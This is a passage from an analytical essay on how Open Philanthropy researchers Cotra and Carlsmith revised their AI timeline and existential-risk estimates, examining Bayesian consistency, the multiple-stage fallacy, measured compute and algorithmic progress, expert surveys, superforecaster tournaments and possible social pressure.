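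The limit is much tighter for people who start with very small numbers. Carlsmith mentions that the philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at one in five million. Someone who holds that view can expect at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance of ever seeing evidence that raises their estimate to 0.2%. If their estimate rises to 1% after a few impressive product launches that they had expected anyway, something was wrong with the original figure. An initial estimate of 5% leaves much more room for justified upward revisions.

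### Carlsmith's diagnosis of his own 5%

Carlsmith gave no reason for the higher figure in his May 2022 note, but he explained it in an essay a year later. Soon after publishing the report, he realized that 5% was too low. He had estimated a 65% chance that APS systems would become feasible by 2070. Dividing 5% by 65% gives about 8%, so his estimate implied that humanity had about a 92% chance of being fine even if such systems became feasible. He expected to be "more than 8% scared" when he imagined facing machines that outdo people at science, strategy and persuasion.

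This reasoning uses a future feeling as evidence, and Carlsmith saw the obvious objection that someone with a phobia of flying knows they will think a crash much more likely once on board, but shouldn't raise their estimate now because of that. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Elga treats a person's future self as an advisor. People who completely trust an advisor's judgment should believe what they expect the advisor to believe, unless the advisor is a future self who has lost information. The rule doesn't help people who expect their judgment to get worse.

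Carlsmith concluded that he trusted his future self, who would have much more data about AI. He also thought he would be better able to judge something as hard to imagine as superintelligence from close up. He applied this reasoning in both directions, so if he expected to feel calmer when the systems arrived, he should be calmer now.

This is a reasonable choice, but consistency did not require it. His low estimate conflicted with how he expected to feel, and he could also have resolved the conflict by concluding that the feeling would be exaggerated. His diagnosis shows that his 2021 views were inconsistent, but it contains no new information about whether alignment is difficult.

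### What earlier dates could and could not explain

The figure of 8% is also the most that earlier dates could have done to Carlsmith's total. If he had become certain that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 and left the other five premises alone, the product would have been:

80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% = 7.9%

A total above 10% therefore requires a conditional risk higher than the 2021 figure of just under 10%. If Carlsmith left his first two premises unchanged, the conditional risk must have risen to more than 19%. If he became certain that the systems would be feasible but kept his 80% estimate that there would be incentives to build them, it must have risen to at least 12.5%.

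In 2021, Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two for scenarios that didn't fit his premises. That would bring his estimate to 6% or 7%, and complete certainty about feasibility could raise it to between 9% and 11%. On the most generous reading, then, earlier dates alone could just about account for his new figure. But he would have had to become completely certain, and the reason he gave for the revision concerned how dangerous the systems would be once they were feasible.

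Carlsmith did not treat his 2021 estimate of 5% as precise. His sensitivity range reached about 40%, and his central estimate shifted with his mood. The new figure is also well inside that range and just above the highest of those central estimates.

A wide range doesn't justify every revision, because the rule about averages still applies. If Carlsmith had given even a one-in-four chance that further thought would take him to 40%, he should have been at 10% or more already. A consistent reasoner also can't expect to swing back and forth forever. The chance of going from 20% to 30% is at most two thirds. The chance of then falling back to 20% is at most seven eighths, since the probability of safety has to rise from 70% to 80%. The chance of ten such round trips is less than half a percent. Katja Grace, a researcher who works on AI forecasting, suggested to Carlsmith that people with moods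 like his can keep only some of the evidence in mind at once, and that different parts stand out on different days. If so, a single day's estimate is less informative than an average over many days.

### The waterfall

Grace also gave Carlsmith an example in which worry rightly rises before it falls. A passenger on a boat travelling down a river thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign after the first mile will say so. A waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passenger. At the start, the chance of dying is 80% × 10%, or 8%. If there is no sign after the first mile, the chance rises to 10%. The passenger is 80% sure at the start that the risk will rise, but is also confident of surviving the trip.

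For AI, the equivalent of the sign would be a long halt in progress. People who think advanced AI will probably arrive and probably be safe should expect to get more worried as it approaches and to feel relief only after the dangerous period. In Carlsmith's 2021 numbers, for example, if he learned only whether APS systems would be feasible, his risk estimate had a 65% chance of rising from 5% to about 8% and a 35% chance of falling to nearly zero.

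The example explains only a limited increase. The missing sign raises the passenger's estimate from 8% to 10%. A passenger who then announces a 50% chance of death must have learned something about the size of the waterfall or changed their mind about it. Similarly, the approach of advanced AI explains a rise to about 8% in Carlsmith's estimate, but not the further rise to 10% and beyond.

It also works only if the passenger can't hear how big the waterfall is until the boat is close. That condition fits poorly with moderate optimism, whose premise D says that failures appear early and in a limited form. If D is right, people should get evidence about the size of the danger in good time, and if the danger is small, that evidence should usually reassure them. A moderate optimist can attribute a small rise in worry to the approach of advanced AI, but a long series of increases would count against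 the view.

### Does multiplying premises make the answer too low?

Several critics thought the original 5% was an artefact of Carlsmith's method. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that people who want to look reasonably uncertain give each step of an argument a probability somewhere near 50%. Six steps at 50% give about 1.6%, and three give 12.5%, whatever the argument is about. He noted that 5% falls between these two figures.

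Yudkowsky illustrates the general problem in *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy* with a forecast from August 2015. The statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, which implied about a 2% chance of winning it. By the time Trump had cleared four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of clearing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 74%. Each probability in such a chain has to assume that all the earlier steps have happened. A candidate who has cleared four hurdles is probably stronger than anyone thought, and so more likely to clear the fifth. Yudkowsky thinks people find it hard to account for this fully when they are only imagining the earlier successes. He adds that they often forget other routes to the same outcome, and that they avoid extreme probabilities even when those are right.

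Carlsmith's fifth premise has a problem much like the one with hurdles. If AI systems seeking power have already caused a trillion dollars of damage, then alignment has turned out to be hard and the safeguards have failed, so things should be more likely to get completely out of control than in an average world. Carlsmith told Soares that he was sympathetic to this point and had been thinking about changing the premise. Raising the premise's probability from 40% to 80%, for example, would bring the total to 10.3%.

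Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report, had a related complaint. He thought that asking how likely a catastrophe was, as Carlsmith did, made people picture one AI system or group of systems going wrong. To be safe, humanity has to reach a state in which no developer anywhere will deploy a system that takes over. That is harder than getting through any one deployment, and might justify very high probabilities for some of the premises. Carlsmith agreed that such a state was important but worried that asking about good outcomes more broadly would bring in misuse, other disasters and many other topics outside his subject.

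Soares and Lifland both put their own numbers on the six premises.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Lifland | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 85% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder | 40% | 75% | 90% |
| 4. Damage above $1 trillion | 65% | 90% | 95% |
| 5. Permanent loss of control | 40% | 80% | 95% |
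| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Total | 5% | 30% | 69% |
| Total if premise 1 is true | 8% | 46% | 81% |

Lifland used the same probability as Carlsmith for the first premise but arrived at a total six times higher, so they disagree only about what happens once the systems are feasible. Dates make little difference with Soares either, since putting his 85% for the first premise into Carlsmith's calculation raises the total only to 6.7%.

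Carlsmith replied that some predictions do require many things to go a certain way, such as being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. He thought multiplying probabilities was the right way to estimate the chance of such an event. The skill, in his view, is to split an argument into its natural steps and identify any hidden factor that makes several of them more likely together. He also doubted that routes outside his premises made up more than half of the risk.

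As a check, Carlsmith had rewritten the argument with three premises, which he put at 65%, 35% and 20%. These also multiply to about 5%, but the match is weaker support than it looks because he admitted he was already used to thinking in terms of the six. Soares provides a better test, because he wrote down three probabilities that came to 77% and then gave quick estimates for all six premises, which came to 69%. Doubling the number of steps lowered his estimate by eight points, a small part of the gap between him and Carlsmith. Most of that gap comes from their different beliefs about alignment and people's ability to correct mistakes.

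*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite bias, in which people can make an event look too likely by listing many separate ways it could happen. Someone who gives 50% to each of three independent routes to disaster ends up at 87.5%. Soares's objection is a good reason to re-examine Carlsmith's later premises, and Carlsmith's own doubts about the fifth suggest that its probability was too low. But the objection doesn't show how far the total should rise.

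### What Cotra's factor of three measures

With Cotra, the quantity that changed was a date. The tripling of her odds for 2036 comes from this ratio:

(0.35 / 0.65) ÷ (0.15 / 0.85) ≈ 3.05

By Bayes' rule, the factor of three is the combined strength of everything that changed Cotra's mind. She specified that this included both her observations and "logical updates", her term for conclusions she had reached by thinking more.

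Standard probability theory doesn't cover this second kind of change, because it describes a reasoner who has already worked out everything that follows from what they know. So the 1/k limit, strictly speaking, doesn't apply to someone who discovers a new argument. It is still useful to people who know their thinking is unfinished, since they can ask how they expect more thought to change their estimates. But most of Cotra's revision came from new arguments, and a large change of that kind doesn't show that she had misread the evidence she had in 2020.

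The factor also depends on her starting point. The spreadsheet she had open in 2021 showed about 20% for 2036, which gives a factor of only about 2.2. She had also lowered the bar for what counts as transformative AI, so the two sets of odds are partly about different events. She never said what probability she would have given the easier milestone in 2020, but if it had been 25%, the true factor would be about 1.6.

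### Tests for moving too slowly or too much

Economists can detect bad updating without knowing what the right forecast was. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, reasoned that a good forecast already includes everything known at the time, so the last revision should not help predict the next one. He examined forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and in 50 of 51 tests, revisions tended to be followed by others in the same direction. The forecasters were reacting to news gradually when they could have adjusted fully at once.

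In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) compare how much people change their minds with how much they learn. They measure the uncertainty in a probability p as p × (1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in probability. For a consistent reasoner, the average movement must equal the average fall in uncertainty.

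Their example is a person who watches two coin tosses and wants to know whether both will be heads. The starting probability is 1/4, so the uncertainty is 1/4 × 3/4, or 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If the first is heads, it rises to 1/2 and then goes to either zero or one, for a movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty. A person who keeps changing their mind by large amounts without becoming any surer is probably overreacting.

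When Augenblick and Rabin applied this to more than 3,000 forecasters who had predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events, they found about 20% more movement than there should have been. The same people tended to move too much on one question after another. Nordhaus's forecasters, by contrast, moved too slowly. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) offers a way to reconcile the two results. It found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets.

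The Open Philanthropy authors have published too few comparable revisions for these tests to apply. Nordhaus's method needs at least two revisions in a row, and preferably dozens, but Carlsmith has published only one. Cotra apparently moved her median again later, to around 2031 or 2032, but for a weaker milestone than transformative AI, so her two revisions aren't strictly comparable.

Augenblick and Rabin's method has the same problem. Cotra's change from 15% to 35% is a movement of 0.04, and Carlsmith's change from 5% to 10% is 0.0025. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their main test only when the total movement is at least 3, about seventy times the two combined. They also show that nobody can reject consistency from one series of very small changes, so these modest movements can't show that Cotra and Carlsmith updated too slowly either. Adding more authors from the same foundation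 wouldn't help much, because people who share evidence and arguments tend to revise their forecasts together.

### Should a reader expect further increases?

If the authors resemble Nordhaus's forecasters, their next revisions will probably go the same way as the last ones, and readers' own estimates should already be higher than the published ones. If they resemble the geopolitical forecasters, some of the increase was an overreaction and will reverse. Cotra gave a reason to suspect the first when she noted that a large revision makes her earlier views look less reasonable, which gives her an incentive to revise too slowly. She also described influences pushing her towards earlier dates, so her account doesn't settle which group the authors resemble.

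The reasons for the revisions are a better guide to future revisions than their direction. Cotra can correct her 2020 hardware prices only once, and lowering the bar for transformative AI moves her forecast earlier only once. Carlsmith also made a single correction when he found that 8% was less than he expected to feel, and none of these changes creates a trend. New evidence about AI could cause more increases, but only if it is worse, or comes faster, than the authors now expect.

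A run of revisions in one direction isn't always a sign of error. Someone learning about a slowly changing trend may be wrong in the same direction several times in a row, even though they couldn't have predicted that direction. Frequently published forecasts also show how easily such a run can end. Between December 2024 and July 2025, one of the people behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, moved their median date for artificial general intelligence from 2032 to 2031 and then to 2033. About a year later, the same group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly earlier dates. On risk, a December 2025 comment apparently by Karnofsky lowered the top of his range.

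Carlsmith also warned against the opposite mistake, keeping a new estimate too close to an old one just to look consistent. If the first estimate was simply wrong, he thought it better to admit it and go straight to the best current view.

Readers who expect further increases can check whether their current estimate already accounts for them. Suppose someone puts the risk at 10% and thinks there is a 30% chance that they will later put it at 20%. To be consistent, they must expect their later estimate to average about 5.7% in the remaining cases. If they can't think of anything they might learn that would lower their estimate that far, it should already be above 10%.

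## The forecasts compared with measured progress and with outside forecasters

A forecaster can follow every rule of consistency and still be wrong. Cotra's 2020 forecast depended on growth rates that other researchers have since measured. Comparing her inputs with those measurements shows which ones were wrong and roughly how many years each error shifted the forecast. Carlsmith's estimate is much harder to check because it concerns a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

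### The growth of effective compute

In his 2025 post *Takeoff speeds update*, John Crox put newer data from Epoch AI into Davidson's model. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander then used Crox's comparison to grade Cotra's report as well, since most of the criticisms apply to both models.

| Growth per year | Assumed by Cotra and Davidson | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training runs | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
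| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute, the product of the two | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Cotra and Davidson came close on how fast spending would grow and how fast the price of computation would fall, so they more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. They left out the smaller effect of companies also starting to run their chips for longer on each leading model, but their large error was in forecasting algorithmic progress.

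The error's effect in years can be estimated from the gap between GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP and a requirement of 10³⁵, which is roughly twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the gap closes in 12 ÷ log₁₀(g) years.

| Correction | Growth per year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Computation only | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| Algorithms only | 8.3-fold | 13 |
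| Both | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Starting from 2020, the gap closes in about 2042 at the assumed rate of progress and in about 2032 at the measured rate. Most of the difference comes from algorithmic progress. Cotra's median was later than 2042 partly because she expected spending to slow eventually.

She took her figure for algorithms mainly from a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained image-recognition networks dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured the computation each needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network. The 2019 network needed 1/44 as much as AlexNet, so the requirement halved about every 16 months, or fell about 1.7-fold a year.

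Cotra slowed this to one halving every two to three years. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, but can't yet do the same with a transformative model, which might also need progress on several separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. If she had kept the 16-month figure, the gap in the example would close in 18 years, so her adjustment explains a little under half of the effect of the algorithmic error. Alexander attributes the rest to the choice of task. Matching AlexNet was an easy task, and later research found that algorithms improve far more slowly on easy tasks, where people have already found the simple improvements, than on hard ones.

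Cotra's model also understated her uncertainty. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those Alexander now treats as the middle of the debate. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety group Apollo Research, traced this overconfidence to her use of single values for the growth rates instead of ranges. He also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed, though he had two more years of data than she had in 2020.

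Cotra's 2022 revision rested mainly on new arguments, such as the lower bar for transformative AI, and left this figure unchanged. The measurements therefore support the direction of her revision but did not prompt it. They also suggest that she should have gone further, because faster algorithms also bring the date forward and she had counted only the lower bar. Even if readers dismiss the lower bar as a change of definition, faster algorithms take about nine years off the example with the original bar.

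However, Alexander's summary overstates how much the measurements change the forecast. He writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Epoch's numbers are entered. In Crox's post, Epoch's growth rates alone move the full automation of the economy only from about 2040 to late 2034. Crox gets this smaller shift despite making a larger correction than the one in Alexander's table, from the model's original growth of about 2.5-fold a year to measured growth of about 12-fold.

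The other years come from a second change, which lowered the effective compute required for full automation. Crox estimated that companies could use the best systems of late 2024 to automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. In Davidson's model, automating all tasks requires six orders of magnitude more effective compute than automating 1% of them. Crox started from the 2024 systems, at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, and arrived at a requirement of 2 × 10³², compared with 10³⁶ in the original. This change alone gives a date of 2032, and both changes together give late 2028. He then manually slowed the model's spending growth, since companies can't multiply their spending forever, and settled on an average of 2030.

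Crox admitted that his 2.5% is hard to ground in data. He supported it partly with results from a set of research engineering problems, on which late-2024 models scored about as well as human researchers when both had about four hours. Someone who accepts his growth rates but rejects this step would get 2034 instead. His most aggressive scenario, in which AI can do every task by the end of 2026, has not come true, with less than a month left.

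The requirement is also the part of Cotra's model that nobody can check yet. Alexander thinks it has held up well, because her highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out and give a result close to the most plausible one, a network the size of the brain with feedback after hours or days. But he bases this judgment on how much further AI seems to have to go, and he says she may have been lucky. A reader of *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a critical reply, thought it was a mistake to publish an estimate that needed so many caveats.

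### How certain is the threefold figure?

Researchers measure the gain from algorithms by how much more computation an older method would need to match a newer one, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three similar estimates. Epoch AI found that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a study of prices found a threefold gain each year, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold.

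Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reached a higher figure by a different route. Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before models master them, so the researchers combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. They assumed that:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%, and α sets how steep the curve is for each benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The method can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models and benchmarks in the data link them.

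They then assumed that capability rises with the logarithm of training computation, F, and with the quality of the algorithms, b:

C = k × ln F + b

To find k, they looked at families of models that Meta had trained at several sizes with the same methods, so that only the computation differed. On average, k was 0.168. Among the leading models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing one by the other shows how much less computation a developer needs after a year to reach the same capability:

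exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The central estimate is therefore a sixfold gain each year, but the three families gave factors from one to fifty. Ho and colleagues distrusted the family with the highest results, though they had no strong reason to leave it out. A single figure for all model sizes may also be too simple, since an improvement can matter more in large training runs than in small ones.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a still higher figure. It finds that, for models from 2023 to 2025, the computation needed to catch up with a level some developer had already reached fell 16- to 60-fold a year. One reader objected that a few models drive the result, including Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose makers had used enormous computation to compensate for poor algorithms, so any efficient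 successor looks like a huge advance by comparison. Without these models, the reader expected something close to the older estimates.

The choice between threefold and sixfold has a fairly small effect on the date. With sixfold, effective compute in the example grows about 22-fold a year and the gap closes in 9 years, compared with 12 for threefold. Cotra's error had a larger effect because her figure was close to one, so her forecast gained almost nothing each year from better algorithms.

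### Benchmark forecasts and time horizons

Some forecasts predict AI performance directly rather than inputs such as effective compute. The benchmark results that Cotra cited as surprising in 2022 had exceeded forecasts that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, commissioned in 2021. On MATH, which consists of competition problems for high-school students, the forecasters expected the best model to score about 13% by June 2022, but it scored about 50%. On MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, they expected about 57%, and the result was about 68%.

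In December 2024, Cotra predicted how AI would perform by the end of 2025. When she scored her predictions, she found that she had expected too much progress on almost every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics questions, where the best score jumped from about 2% to 24% when OpenAI announced its o3 model a week after her prediction.

She underestimated revenue, however. She expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to rise from $4.5 billion to $17 billion, and it reached about $30.5 billion. The starting figure she was given may have been too low. A friend of hers estimated it at $6.4 billion, and from there her forecast growth rate would have given about $24 billion, which would make her error modest. She noted that people more often underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate practical usefulness, and that she had done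 the reverse. In 2022, slow commercial progress had been one of her reasons for forecasting later dates, so the revenue figures remove part of that case.

Her next large forecasting error concerned software engineering. METR, a research group where Cotra now works, measures AI systems by their *time horizon*. Its staff collect software tasks, estimate how long each would take a human expert, and find the task length at which an AI system succeeds about half the time. A system with a five-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that take an expert five hours. It may finish them much faster than the expert, since the hours describe the tasks' difficulty.

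In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was just under five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate the longest would reach slightly under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised this estimate to 24 hours in case the trend had sped up, and gave only a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours.

By early March, she thought this was far too low. She explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that METR had put the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, only two and a half months after its predecessor came out. Taken literally, that is a doubling every two months. But the estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and the lower end is barely above the previous model's score.

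Cotra put more weight on the individual tasks. METR had 19 tasks that it expected to take a person more than eight hours. The new model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a compiler from very precise instructions, work that would take one person weeks or months. She now expected horizons of more than 100 hours by the end of the year. Going from 12 hours to 100 in ten months would take about three doublings, or one about every three and a quarter months.

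Cotra doubted that METR could build enough long tasks to check this, and METR has since warned in an article's headline that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Very long horizons may also be less meaningful than short ones. Nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, but most year-long software projects consist of many shorter jobs. A team of AI agents that can each manage two weeks of work might therefore handle projects of almost any size. Cotra thought this would only partly work, because splitting six months of work into pieces that need no shared understanding might take two months.

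Other data also suggest that progress sped up. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of leading models rose about twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none, so the finding is weak by itself. But METR's researchers had separately noticed that the horizon's doubling time shortened from seven months to four during 2024, around the time developers started training models to reason at length before answering.

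Cotra's record since 2020 is too mixed to suggest a simple rule for correcting her forecasts. Her dates for transformative AI were probably too late and her January 2026 forecast was too low, but in between she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark. Shifting all her short-range forecasts towards faster progress would have made most of the 2025 ones less accurate.

### What AI researchers expected

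Surveys of AI researchers give a comparison from outside Open Philanthropy's circle. The research group AI Impacts contacted researchers who had published at leading conferences or, for the 2023 survey, in a leading journal, regardless of their views on risk. In 2022, it contacted about 4,270 people and received 738 responses. In 2023, it received 2,778 responses, from about 15% of those it contacted.

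*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compared surveys from two years. Both surveys asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming science continues without major disruption. Some respondents instead answered a question about automating every *occupation*, and others estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

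| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance that machines can do every task | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance that machines can do every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | 2164 | 2116 |
| Extinction or similar from AI advances, median | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction or similar from failure to control AI, median | 10% | 10% |
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, given such machines, median | 5% | 5% |
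| Extremely bad long-run outcome, given such machines, mean | 14% | 9% |

The researchers brought the main date forward by 13 years but did not raise their estimates of the risk. On one question they became less worried on average, and the share who saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%. Earlier dates would automatically affect Carlsmith's total for 2070, but not these answers, because none of the risk questions had a deadline. The researchers seem to have treated the events of 2023 as evidence that advanced AI would arrive sooner, with little bearing on how dangerous it would be.

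The timing also suggests that Cotra was not following the rest of the field. The 2022 survey took place in the summer when she published her new dates, and researchers' median date was then 2060, only a year earlier than in 2016. (AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* originally gave 2059, but a later correction to the data changed it to 2060.) Researchers' dates moved sharply in the following year, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, by which time Cotra had already moved hers by ten years. The comparison is rough, because the survey's milestone, machines that do every task better than people, is harder than hers.

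The answers depend heavily on the wording. The 2023 medians for AI doing every task and AI doing every occupation are 69 years apart, though the two sound like nearly the same achievement. People who named a year for a given probability put even odds 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for a given year put them 34 years away. The risk answers are also inconsistent. The median probability was higher for extinction through failure to control AI than for extinction caused by AI in any way, which is impossible because the second includes the first.

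These inconsistencies make the estimates themselves unreliable, but the change between the surveys is easier to trust because the questions stayed the same. Even the later of the two 2023 estimates, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years. The second survey drew on six venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that this made little difference. Forecasts for shorter-range milestones shifted less. Researchers moved 21 of 32 tasks earlier and 11 later, with an average change of one year.

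### What superforecasters expected

Superforecasters are people selected for an excellent record of predicting world events over short periods. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. It ran from June to October, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* explains that the organizers rewarded participants both for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Participants made the last changes to their forecasts on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT was released.

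The specialists' median chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%, according to Longterm Wiki. The groups also disagreed about how soon artificial general intelligence would arrive. The specialists gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a leading writer on AI risk, would affirm by 2030 that it exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%. Months of paid argument did little to bring the groups' views closer.

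By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI achieved.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
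| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off every time. The four results would favour the specialists' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but the same general improvement in language models produced all of them, so the evidence is much weaker. The Olympiad result alone favours the specialists' view by a little under four to one.

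The superforecasters were least accurate about training costs. In 2022, they forecast that the most expensive training run would cost $35 million by 2024, $100 million by 2030 and $300 million by 2050. In a comment under *Takeoff speeds update*, Crox cites an Epoch AI estimate of $400 million for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025. By that estimate, developers passed the superforecasters' 2050 figure about 25 years early. Cotra's 2020 assumption of $1 billion by 2025 was two and a half times the estimate, but much closer than the superforecasters' forecasts.

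The pessimists did better still on the Olympiad. Christiano, whose arguments had influenced Cotra, had given about an 8% chance of a gold medal by 2025, while Yudkowsky had given 16%. All of these forecasters thought a gold medal unlikely, but Yudkowsky thought it about seven times as likely as the superforecasters did. Of the forecasters compared here, those who expected advanced AI sooner usually predicted these intermediate results more accurately. Their forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive can't be checked yet, because it hasn't been developed.

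Over all 38 questions in the tournament, however, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, because specialists had been even more optimistic than superforecasters about hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Individual members of both groups did no better than a formula that extended the existing trend. Many questions concerned slow changes or unlikely events, which favours such a formula, but the result is still some evidence for Cotra's method of projecting measured trends, provided the measurements are right.

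### Why being right about progress is not enough

People who foresaw fast progress are not necessarily right about the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute tested a related idea by comparing the participants' short-range accuracy with their estimates of existential risk. The correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

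This test covered questions about energy and weapons as well as AI, so it can't rule out a link between foresight about AI and beliefs about AI risk. The specialists' forecasts of AI progress were closer to what happened, and their estimates of AI risk were higher, which fits such a link. But the two groups differ in many other ways. For example, people who already worry about AI are more likely to become specialists in it.

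The deeper difficulty is that the same evidence can matter a great deal for dates and hardly at all for danger. In 2021, Carlsmith gave a 40% chance to his third premise, that alignment is much harder. If high mathematics scores were equally likely whether this was true or false, learning of them would leave the 40% unchanged. To raise it to 50%, the scores would have to be one and a half times as likely in the world where alignment is hard:

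(0.4 / 0.6) × 1.5 = 1, or even odds

Faster progress may raise the risk by leaving less time to solve alignment, but showing this would take evidence about how much safety work depends on the time available, which benchmarks don't provide. The measured progress gave Cotra good reason to move her dates earlier, even if she cited other reasons. It offers much less support for the rise in Carlsmith's risk estimate, since earlier dates alone can explain little of that rise.

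The Forecasting Research Institute later tried to find short-range questions that do bear on the danger. It brought together 22 people in two groups. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

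## The evidence for social pressure

Cotra said she had changed her forecast mostly by thinking and talking, and Carlsmith at first gave no reason for his higher estimate. Social pressure might explain these changes. Perhaps the authors wanted to sound respectable in 2020 and 2021, which kept their first numbers mild. If so, moderate optimism never had as much support as it seemed to. Or perhaps worried friends and colleagues pushed the later numbers up, which would make the revisions a poor reason to give up moderate optimism.

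| | If respectability lowered the first numbers | If worried peers raised the later ones |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Numbers rise once outsiders accept alarming views | Numbers rise when the authors' friends change their minds, whatever outsiders think |
| Direction | People give higher numbers in private than under their own names | Authors move towards their circle's view and stop near it |
| Reasons | Authors cite things they could have said at the start | Authors cite their circle's arguments and neglect outside critics |

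Ordinary learning would look much the same as peer pressure. If someone in a group of friends finds a good argument, the group changes its mind, and the members who publish forecasts revise them.

The timing counts against the idea that the forecasters revised because alarming views about AI had become respectable. ChatGPT made such views far more acceptable to outsiders, but Carlsmith revised six months before its release and Cotra almost four months before. A basic version of Davidson's model existed in 2021, and Karnofsky's remark about odds under 10% or over 90% first appeared in August 2022, although people usually quote his blog post from that December. The dates do fit peer pressure, however, because by Cotra's account short timelines had already become much more common on LessWrong.

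### The pressures Cotra described

Cotra listed her own possible biases in her August 2022 update. She thought a large revision would lower people's opinion of her earlier judgment. Keeping some hope that the 2020 dates were right might be better for her reputation, so she had a reason to revise too little.

Other pressures pushed her towards earlier dates. Most of her social circle believed in short timelines at a gut level, and she suspected that this helped many of them feel justified in staking their careers on AI risk. The earlier dates also made her own choices since 2020 look better. For two years people had constantly told her that her timelines were too long and hardly ever that they were too short, although she thought almost everyone else in the world, including economists and machine-learning researchers, would have said they were too short. She admitted she had been less curious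 about those people's objections than she should have been. She also mostly pictured worlds in which AI moves fast, partly because slow ones are harder to imagine and less gripping.

After the revision, she thought she might be near the median of the people she saw most, or might still expect later dates than they did, which is roughly what peer pressure would have produced.

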